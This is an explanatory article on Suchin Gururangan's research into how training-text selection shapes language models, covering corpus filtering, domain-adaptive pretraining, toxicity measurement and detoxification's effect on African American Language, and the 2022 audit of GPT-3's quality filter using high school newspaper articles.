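# Suchin Gururangan on whose language counts as high-quality training data

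## How the choice of training text shapes a language model

Suchin Gururangan is a computer scientist who studies how training text shapes what a language model produces. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them, using text its developers collect. In this area, Gururangan is best known for a 2022 study that rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used to pick web pages for its model GPT-3 and examined whose writing the filter preferred. His earlier papers explain why the choice of training text matters.

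Gururangan received his doctorate in 2024 from the University of Washington, where Luke Zettlemoyer and Noah Smith advised him. He then joined Meta as a research scientist. He had apparently left by October 2025, since the acknowledgments of *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), which he co-wrote, mention his contributions "during his time at Meta". Almost all his public views appear in co-written papers and are shared with his co-authors.

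### From web crawl to training corpus

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, or corpus. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers cut the archive down in a series of steps before training on it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, published unusually full counts for these steps in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on its open model.

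The institute's engineers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024, which held about 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites on a blocklist, along with pages that were too short, too long, highly repetitive or had too many symbols. They also used a language identification filter to remove pages that it didn't classify as English. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

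The next step removed duplicates, which arise because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another's articles. Removing exact copies cut what remained by 67%, and removing near-copies cut the rest by 23%. A last pass deleted repeated passages within and across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

The team then graded the pages for quality. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that selects web pages for pretraining. The usual classifier is trained on two sets of text, one that its developers treat as good and one of ordinary web pages, and then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good set. For Olmo 3, the good set contained answers to questions and conversations with chatbots; other developers have used Wikipedia, books or news. The Olmo 3 team sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each.

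In the last step, mixing, the engineers trained many very small models on different blends of text, fitted a statistical model to the results, and chose the blend that it predicted would do best on a set of test tasks. The choice of test tasks therefore also affected which text was included. Pages with high quality scores could be included several times. The finished corpus contained 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of the original number. These documents made up 76% of the training text, and most of the rest was academic papers, computer code and mathematical pages.

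Much of the removed text was spam, repetition or text in other languages, but the final step removed documents based on topic and quality score. It cut the pool from 9.7 billion documents to 3.15 billion, and every document it removed had already passed the checks for spam, language and duplication.

Other corpora are built in a similar way. *CORTEX* (2026) lists language identification and removal of duplicates for four well-known ones: FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC. Some developers add a toxicity filter, which drops pages that an automatic classifier rates as abusive. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Google and DeepMind have reported doing this.

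A page removed at any of these steps has no effect on the model, because pretraining uses only the text in the corpus. The model receives a stretch of that text and predicts the next piece, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. The model may still learn the facts on a missing page, because other pages repeat them, as happens with a widely reported event. But if a way of writing occurs mainly on pages that a filter rejects, few other pages remain from which the model could learn it. Developers can add the missing text in later training, but only if they know it is missing.

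### A second round of pretraining

Researchers can measure how much the choice of text matters by training a finished model on more text of a known kind. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) did this in *Don't Stop Pretraining* with RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers had pretrained on more than 160 gigabytes of English encyclopedia articles, news, literary works and web pages. It was an open question whether a model trained on such varied text would still benefit from specialization.

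Gururangan's team assembled text from four domains: 2.68 million biomedical papers, 2.22 million computer science papers, 11.9 million news articles and 24.75 million Amazon reviews. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each domain separately, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining. They then tested each adapted model on two classification tasks from its domain.

They also tried task-adaptive pretraining, a variant that takes less computation because the extra text is only the task's own unlabeled training material. To check whether any additional text would have helped, whatever its subject, they repeated the tests with models adapted to an unrelated domain. For example, they tested the model adapted to computer science papers on the news tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.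 A perfect score is 100, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa alone | Own domain | Unrelated domain | Task text only | Domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (biomedicine) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Roles of sentences in abstracts (biomedicine) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of citations (computer science) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
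| Relations between terms (computer science) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Extreme partisanship (news) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Article topic (news) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews (reviews) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (reviews) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Training on text from the right domain raised the score on seven tasks and left one unchanged, while text from the wrong domain lowered it on five. On the two computer science tasks, even news articles helped a little, and on the helpfulness task, text from the wrong domain made no difference. So adding text does not always help, and which text is better depends on what the model will be used for.

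Gains were roughly larger in domains whose vocabulary differed more from that of RoBERTa's original corpus. The team had compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain with those in text like that corpus, and found heavy overlap for news and reviews but not for the two kinds of scientific paper. The largest gain was 12.4 points, in classifying the purpose of citations in computer science papers. That figure is uncertain because the test set had only 139 examples and RoBERTa's own score on it varied widely from run to run. The ten-point loss on partisanship is also uncertain, since it was measured on only 65 articles.

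Closely matched text could also make up for a smaller quantity. In one experiment on medical abstracts with only 500 labeled examples, a model pretrained on 27 megabytes of closely related text scored 83.4, while one pretrained on 47 gigabytes of general biomedical papers scored 82.5. But close matching also made models narrower. On each of two biomedical tasks, a model adapted to the other task's text did worse than one adapted to the task's own text.

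RoBERTa is small and old by present standards, so the exact scores are of historical interest, but developers still use the practice. Olmo 3's developers, for example, follow pretraining with a stage they call midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) rich in mathematics, code and question answering.

### Toxic text in, toxic text out

Unwanted training text can presumably make a model worse in some ways, just as chosen text can make it better at reading chemistry. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce abusive language that nobody asked for.

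There was far too much text for people to read, so the team scored it with Perspective API, a free automated service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. The service gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or disrespectful. The team treated scores of 0.5 and above as toxic. To check the service, three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 texts written by the model GPT-2. They agreed with the service 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% of the time on the GPT-2 texts.

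They took 100,000 test sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus used to train GPT-2, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut every sentence in half and gave the first half to five models as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt.

With non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 50% of the time. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, had the highest rate at 60%, and the team found correspondingly high toxicity in that book corpus. With toxic prompts, GPT-2's rate reached 88%.

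The 48% is how often GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of its writing that is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 outputs passed the 0.5 toxicity threshold.

The team then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Domain-adaptive pretraining on non-toxic web documents lowered its chance of producing something toxic from 48% to 23%. The same treatment with toxic documents raised it to 77%, which is good evidence that the text was responsible and not the extra training. Blocking a list of swearwords achieved very little (43%). A method called PPLM, which steers the model away from toxic wording while it writes, reached 17%, but the team had the resources to generate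 only ten continuations per prompt for it, so this figure makes the method look more effective than it was. No method eliminated toxic output. Given toxic prompts, the model retrained on non-toxic text still produced something toxic 59% of the time.

Gururangan and his colleagues used Perspective to measure toxicity in two corpora of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic and 4.3% of those in OpenAI's original corpus, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. Each corpus holds about eight million documents, so OpenAI's contained well over 300,000 rated toxic. By matching the two corpora, the researchers established that GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which it had banned.

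Gehman and colleagues advised developers to publish where their text comes from, with source addresses and dates. They said developers should recognize that using Reddit votes to judge the worth of text favors the people who use Reddit, who are disproportionately male, and should involve a system's eventual users in such decisions. They also warned against filtering out toxic text with Perspective. Toxicity classifiers were known to overrate the toxicity of text by African American authors, so filtering could remove that text, and the resulting model might then work less well for people who are not white.

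### What detoxification did to African American Language

A year later, an experiment supported this warning. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), with Gururangan again among the authors, tested what happens to minority speech when developers make a model less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* focuses on African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. The paper calls it African American English and compares it with what it calls White-aligned English.

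They applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

- domain-adaptive pretraining, on comments that human raters had labeled non-toxic
- PPLM
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- output filtering, in which the model writes ten continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic

The main measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The test texts were tweets in AAL, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers used Perspective to filter out toxic tweets, so that a rise in perplexity on the rest would mean the model had become worse at predicting harmless language.

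Every method they could measure by perplexity made prediction worse on harmless White-aligned tweets, and the damage was greater for the other two groups. Output filtering could not be measured this way because it doesn't change the model's predictions. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The most striking results for AAL came from GeDi, which has an adjustable strength. With GeDi switched off, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAL as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting plotted it was almost 400 times as high.

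That last ratio comes from an extreme setting, so it is a poor guide to the effects of mild detoxification. Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting than GeDi's default for their main comparison, because the default made perplexity nearly infinite. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. They acknowledge that some of the general loss probably arose because the methods were trained on website comments but tested on tweets. However, the AAL and White-aligned tweets were versions of the same messages, so the change of platform does not by itself explain the gap between them.

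The team also had crowdworkers compare the treated models' continuations of 50 prompts in each variety with those of plain GPT-2. The crowdworkers judged the treated models less toxic, but also less fluent and more likely to wander off the subject. Fluency and relevance consistently declined more when the prompt was in AAL. Readers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often with AAL prompts as with White-aligned ones.

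"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" traces the problem to the labels. All four methods depend on examples that people have labeled as toxic or not. Crowdworkers who do not know AAL often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. A classifier trained on such labels therefore associates both AAL and mentions of minorities with toxicity. Domain-adaptive pretraining on "clean" text makes the model forget AAL along with the insults, and the steering methods push its output away from both. Gururangan and his coauthors argue that speakers of AAL would have to switch to White-aligned English to get decent service from such a system.

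These experiments changed models after pretraining and did not filter a pretraining corpus. The threefold gap already existed before any treatment, which is consistent with a corpus that contained little AAL, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Measuring toxicity in 2026

GPT-2 is obsolete, and developers now train models to follow instructions and refuse abuse before releasing them. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared models with and without this later training in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, again using Perspective to score toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.3% in the pretrained version to 2.6% in the instruction-trained one. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 98.8% to 62.8%. These rates are defined differently from those in *RealToxicityPrompts*, so they can't be used to measure progress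 since 2020, and the models tested are well behind today's. The results do suggest that later training hides much of the toxicity models learn in pretraining, but hides less of it when the prompt is toxic.

Most of these numbers come from Perspective API. It is still running as of early December 2026, but will remain active only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

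Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it acquired. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted it to an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, which resembles no real body of text. Jigsaw also retrained the system without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version, the number of prompts counted as toxic fell by 49%. The 48% and 23% for GPT-2 therefore depend on one version of the system and can't be reproduced. The comparison between them is more reliable than either figure, since the same version scored both models.

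Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring the toxicity of text, has well-documented biases. Early versions rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The service overestimates the toxicity of African American Language and reclaimed slurs, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders cannot find out why, because Jigsaw never documented who labeled the training examples or how. Twenty-nine of the reviewed papers used Perspective to filter training text, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When a developer uses it for both, the evaluation cannot detect what the filter wrongly removed, because both make the same errors.

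Replacements include OpenAI's moderation service and open models such as Llama Guard. Hartmann and colleagues judge that none has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its documentation warns of bias toward "already vulnerable minority groups".

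## Whose writing GPT-3's quality filter preferred

OpenAI took 60% of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, using a quality filter to choose the pages. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described the filter in a short appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, but OpenAI released neither the filter nor the corpus. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from that description and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban places tended to score higher. The differences were modest, and the evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

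### How the filter chose pages

OpenAI's engineers first trained a classifier. Its examples of high-quality text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. Its examples of ordinary web text came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more typical of the reference corpora and negative if it is more typical of the ordinary web. To score a new page, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a quality score between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the page's wording, so truth, clarity and usefulness don't directly affect it.

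OpenAI used a random cutoff for each page instead of a fixed one. The program drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. A setting called alpha, which OpenAI fixed at 9, controls how rare the large values are. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that were unlike the reference corpora.

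The chance of keeping a page follows from this rule. The documentation of NumPy, the software library whose random generator OpenAI used, gives the probability density of a draw x, which for an alpha of 9 is 9/(x + 1)¹⁰. The chance that a draw exceeds some number t is the area under this curve beyond t, or 1/(1 + t)⁹. Replacing t with 1 minus the score gives:

chance of keeping a page = 1/(2 − score)⁹

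The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and ended with 570 gigabytes. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the share discarded at about 98.7%. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 directly on versions of the reference corpora. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text that survived filtering.

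### Rebuilding the filter

Gururangan and colleagues had to find substitutes for two of the three reference corpora. They used OpenWebText in place of WebText, and Books3, a large collection of copyrighted e-books, in place of OpenAI's books, whose source OpenAI never identified. They took 80 million words from each of these and from Wikipedia, and 240 million words from a September 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl for comparison. After trying 100 random combinations of settings, they chose a version of the filter that used single words and pairs of adjacent words. It classified 91.7% of the test documents correctly, with an F1 score of 90.4.

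These figures show that the replica could tell the reference corpora from ordinary web pages, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it would give each page the same score as OpenAI's filter. Other attempts to rebuild the filter suggest that the share of pages kept depends on the details. *Data-Juicer* (2023) reports a version with an F1 score of 97.5 that kept about the same share as OpenAI's. *The Pile* (2021), an open training corpus, used a different type of classifier, which would have kept 6% of pages at OpenAI's setting of alpha, compared with about 1.3% for OpenAI's filter. It also started from a different selection of Common Crawl, which may explain some of the gap. The replica is therefore a better guide to which kinds of text scored higher than to how much of each kind OpenAI kept.

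The researchers had reason to expect a social slant, because a fairly narrow group writes the reference corpora. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and less likely to come from rural areas. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors include the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but only 17% of newsroom staff.

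### Why school newspapers

Web corpora rarely include information about who wrote a page, so researchers cannot count whose text a filter removes. School newspapers have known locations, which researchers can link to public records on each school and its surroundings. The student writers are close in age and write for similar readers, but their topics range from elections to school dances. Gururangan's team expected schools in richer areas to produce text closer to professional journalism, because local income affects how much a school can spend.

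Gururangan and colleagues found 2,483 schools whose newspapers used the same website template and downloaded 1.95 million articles. They kept only high school articles from 2010 to 2019, and dropped video and photo pages and any school with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools across every state. They matched each school to its ZIP code and county, and took demographic data from the US Census and the National Center for Education Statistics.

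The sample is not representative of American schools. The poorest schools may have no newspaper online, and the richest may have their own publishing platforms. The researchers suspect that adding these schools would extend the trends they found, but they didn't test this. Teachers probably also edited some of the articles. The demographic data describe schools, ZIP codes and counties rather than individual writers, so a poor student at a school in a rich area counts as part of that area.

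### Which articles scored high

School articles generally scored lower than professional news, as expected, because the filter used professional news as an example of high-quality writing. It gave 0.001 to a short interview in which a graduating senior recalls a favorite class and advises younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work, and 0.99 to a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick.

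To find out what drove the scores, the team identified ten topics in 10,000 opinion pieces using a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. They then used regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Below, one point means 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Scores varied widely by subject. On average, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Pieces about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food, music 11 and film 6, while pieces about holidays and dances scored 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Each doubling of length raised it by 9, so a 1,200-word piece would score about 18 points higher than a 300-word piece on the same subject. Together these features explained 34% of the variation in scores.

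### Which schools scored high

For the demographic analysis, the team averaged the scores of each school newspaper's articles and compared 968 schools. They left out schools that lacked the necessary records, and those in ZIP codes where the median home was worth $1 million or more, because the census reports no values above that figure.

They also ran the regression two other ways, once adding the racial makeup of each school and once adding the county's Republican vote share in the 2016 presidential election. The table gives the estimated change in a school's average score, in points, with the other listed factors held constant. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for them.

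| Difference between schools | Main version | Race added | Party vote added |
|---|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 | −7.3 | −2.1 (n.s.) |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.7 (n.s.) | +0.3 (n.s.) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Twice as many students per teacher | −0.7 (n.s.) | −0.8 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) |
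| Public school | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Magnet school | +1.3 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Charter school | +3.3 (n.s.) | +3.5 | +2.7 (n.s.) |
| All students Asian instead of none | | +8.1 | |
| All votes Republican instead of none | | | −11.4 |
| Share of variation explained | 14.0% | 15.2% | 16.4% |

The first two rows compare opposite extremes. In the main version, a one-point gain corresponds to a rural share about 14 percentage points lower, a share of graduates 17 percentage points higher, or home values twice as high. Public schools scored slightly higher than private ones, which doesn't fit the simple idea that richer schools always score higher.

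Local education is the best supported of the three main factors, since its effect remains significant in all three versions of the regression. The effect of rurality disappears when party vote is added. The effect of home values disappears in both alternative versions, so the evidence for an independent effect of wealth is weak. Gururangan and colleagues point out that these variables overlap heavily. Rural counties vote Republican more often, and schools with more Asian students tend to be in areas with expensive homes, so the effects are hard to separate. They left party vote out of their main version because they considered wealth and geography more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data, and the version with party vote explains slightly more of the variation.

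The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about how the filter treats African American Language (AAL), because a school's racial makeup isn't a measure of how its students write, and articles written for a school newspaper may contain little AAL. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a later audit of AAL in pretraining corpora, includes a similar rebuilt filter.

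The main version of the regression leaves 86% of the variation between schools unexplained. The researchers reply that any share demographics can explain is notable, because the filter works only from the text. A link between a school's location and its score must therefore come from what students wrote or how they wrote it. But the regression didn't account for topic, so it can't show whether rural students wrote about different subjects, such as school events instead of national politics, or about the same subjects in a different style.

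Later summaries often leave out how modest the effects are. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the preference for wealthy, educated and urban areas as a general tendency of filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, but gives no effect size. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models* (2024), Gururangan writes that current corpora favor text from "the most powerful authors in society". The school data alone don't support a claim that strong, since they concern teenagers and the places where they go to school. The claim rests at least as much on other researchers' findings about who writes Wikipedia, books and news.

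### What the difference could mean for a page

Small effects can add up when they point the same way. The table compares two invented schools that differ in only four respects. Its last column uses the main version of the regression.

| | School A | School B | Predicted advantage of A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county | 0% | 60% | 4.1 |
| Adults with degrees | 60% | 20% | 2.4 |
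| Median home value | $800,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 |
| Students | 2,000 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 9.7 |

Under OpenAI's rule, a score 0.1 higher can nearly double a page's chance of staying in the corpus. If an article from School B scores 0.5 and one from School A scores 0.6, the first has a 2.6% chance of staying and the second has a 4.8% chance. Lower on the scale, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the chance from 0.8% to 1.5%.

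This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to any school's articles. It applies OpenAI's rule to the replica's scores and treats a difference between averages as a difference between two articles. An article's chance of being kept rises steeply near the top of the scale, so the number kept from each school depends heavily on its highest-scoring articles. The filter could keep quite different numbers from two schools with the same average score.

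Gururangan and colleagues could not measure how the filter's preferences affected GPT-3, because they did not have its training text or the original filter. They also did not train their own model on the school articles, many of which were by minors.

Gao, a researcher at EleutherAI, had tested how such filtering affects models, but not whose writing it removed. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, using OpenAI's rule and a similar classifier, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 40 gigabytes, from each. Average accuracy on 13 tasks improved at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost all the tasks, the best model came from a less strict filter than the strictest one, though results on several were too noisy to show a trend. The strictest filter discarded 93% of the pages, a smaller share than OpenAI discarded.

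Gao's explanation is that a classifier's score is only a stand-in for quality. When developers filter aggressively for high scores, they increasingly get pages that share surface features with the reference corpus, and lose other good text. He found some support for this in the filtered text. As the filter became stricter, the share of text resembling books and medical abstracts eventually fell, although few people would call either low quality.

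### Comparing the scores with human judgments

Text from some places might score higher because it is better. To test whether the filter's scores match what people ordinarily mean by quality, Gururangan and colleagues compared them with three kinds of human judgment. They say each kind has its own biases, which matters for their wider argument about language ideology, people's shared beliefs about which language is better.

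Gururangan and colleagues first scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with so many articles, a large difference would have been hard to miss. An article from an unreliable outlet claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. The accuracy ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from unreliable outlets may have been accurate, but the result fits the design of the filter, which relies on vocabulary, because false news uses much the same vocabulary as true news.

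The second comparison used 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which examiners had already graded. The correlation between grade and quality score was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The essay question affected the quality score far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are typically scored 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide typically scored 0.05, so a weak essay about advertising would usually outscore an excellent one about travel. The researchers note that the travel question tends to draw out personal experiences.

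Last, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Nonfiction and novels scored fairly well, but poetry and plays scored low. This is the least surprising of the three results, because the classifier learned from encyclopedia articles, web pages and a book collection whose most common authors are prolific writers of popular fiction. Even excellent poems and plays look unlike most of that text.

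## Whether any standard of text quality is neutral

The filter's scores disagreed with three kinds of human judgment, but Gururangan and colleagues don't conclude that developers should simply switch to a better standard. They argue that no standard is neutral:

1. A quality classifier takes its standard from its reference corpus.
2. The usual reference corpora come from a narrow group of writers.
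3. A developer who uses such a classifier therefore adopts a language ideology, in this case the belief that text by wealthy, urban and educated people is worth more as training material.
4. Every alternative standard carries a language ideology of its own.
5. So "there is no truly general-purpose corpus", and the right text depends on what a model is for.

### Who writes the reference text

The claim that text treated as high quality comes from a narrow group of writers has the most evidence. Besides the imbalances among newsroom staff and Wikipedia's editors, a fairly small number of people write most of Wikipedia. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. The Reddit users who shared the links used to build WebText are mostly male and tend to be young and liberal-leaning.

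Books are a less obvious case, since the popular American and British authors most common in Books3 are hardly a literary elite. Books are a narrow sample more because of who gets published. A 2020 survey found that Black people made up only 5% of the American publishing industry.

Gururangan and colleagues use examples, not a systematic test, to argue that alternative standards of text quality aren't neutral. Readers trust news more when its politics match their own. By 2016, 84% of Pulitzer Prizes had gone to white authors and 84% to men. A filter based on popularity reflects the preferences of the people who vote, and even simple rules can favor long documents over accurate ones. In his thesis, Gururangan argues that a raw web crawl isn't neutral either, because people decide what a web archive preserves and how.

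### Evidence and value judgments

These findings show which text gets high scores and who tends to write text like it, but not that the low-scoring text deserved a place in GPT-3's corpus. Gururangan and colleagues base that conclusion on a value judgment, that informal or lightly edited writing is "no less high quality" than news and matters just as much to the people who use it. A reader could accept every figure and still want a model to write like an encyclopedia. Under their argument, developers can still aim for that, but they have to defend it as a choice.

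Sociolinguists use "language ideology" for any shared belief about language, so the term implies neither bad intent nor error, though it can sound like an accusation. Under a definition this broad, it is almost trivially true that every filter reflects one. It is more useful to ask which assumptions a filter contains and how much they change the corpus. The argument that filters aren't neutral is much stronger when a filter chooses between readable pages by different kinds of people than when it removes thousands of copies of the same privacy policy, which hardly anyone would defend keeping.

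The conclusion about general-purpose corpora has some experimental support. In Gururangan's earlier work with RoBERTa, further training on text from outside the task's domain lowered scores on five of eight tasks. But those experiments adapted a small model and don't establish that one very large corpus must serve some users badly.

### What they recommend

Gururangan and colleagues accept that developers must select text somehow, since nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write. At a minimum, they want developers to document what they include and why, even if the reason is that the text was easy to get or improved performance. They also suggest that developers:

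- collect text from people and viewpoints that are poorly represented
- include more genres
- adopt more careful rules for exclusion
- examine what their filters remove
- develop standard checks for bias in what they include
- abandon the idea of a general-purpose corpus

Some of these steps conflict with other aims. Finding out whose text a filter removes requires information about authors, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting it at scale would be a form of surveillance. Abandoning the general-purpose corpus is more radical than the other steps, which would all improve a single shared corpus.

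### Choosing filters by test scores

A developer could reply that text is high quality if training on it produces a better model, and that experiments can show which text does this without any theory of good writing.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) chose their filter this way in *DataComp-LM*. Gururangan is one of the paper's 59 authors. The team kept the model design and training procedure fixed, varied the training text, and tested the resulting models on 53 tasks. The best filtering method they compared was a simple classifier called fastText, which relied on words and pairs of words, much like the replica of GPT-3's filter.

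The important difference was in the examples of good text. Li's team used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers based partly on the output of OpenAI's models, and high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The team kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

They compared this choice with more traditional ones by training models with about 7 billion parameters. The core score below averages 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

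| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (Reddit-linked pages) | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |

The new examples beat the GPT-3 mix by 3.5 points on the core score. The MMLU results in these short runs are too close to guessing to mean much. With far more training text, including some code and mathematics, a model of the same size reached 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but Meta used 6.6 times as much computation.

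Wikipedia and books also did poorly by this standard when mixed with filtered web text. In tests with a smaller model, replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code lowered the core score from 31.1 to 29.9. The same change had helped when the web text was less well filtered.

Expert readers weren't a reliable guide either, which weakens the case for treating their judgment as a neutral standard. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether documents would be useful for training, with three people judging each document. All three agreed on only 281 of the 499 documents. A filter that used a language model to judge whether a document was helpful matched these judgments better than the fastText classifiers did, but the model trained on its selections was worse.

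*DataComp-LM* is consistent with part of the 2022 argument. Gururangan and colleagues had accepted performance as a reason for choosing text if developers stated it openly, and Li and colleagues stated it, tested it and released their data. But Gururangan and colleagues had also recommended looking closely at what filters exclude. Li and colleagues tested the finished model's output for bias but did not examine whose pages the filter had removed, and they named fairness as an area for future work. They also relied on Reddit votes for their examples of good text, though the 2022 paper had criticized those votes as the judgment of an unrepresentative group.

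### What a quality score measures

In Gao's 2021 experiment, overly strict filtering made models worse, which was early evidence that quality scores can be a poor guide to performance. Li and colleagues found the opposite over the range they tested. The core score rose from 38.7 to 41.0 when they tightened the filter from the top 20% of pages to the top 10%. They used different examples of good text, and had already removed duplicates and much of the spam. The effect of strict filtering therefore depends on the examples chosen and on what earlier steps have removed.

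Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation of how these filters work. If a classifier is ideal and sees equal numbers of good and ordinary examples, a document's score is:

score = frequency in the reference corpus / (frequency in the reference corpus + frequency on the ordinary web)

Suppose one style makes up 2% of the reference corpus and 4% of the web. Its score is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. A second style that makes up 0.5% of the reference corpus and 0.1% of the web scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The classifier gives the first style a lower score even though the reference corpus contains four times as much of it. So the first step of the 2022 argument needs refining, because the standard comes from the contrast between the reference corpus and the web, not from the reference corpus alone.

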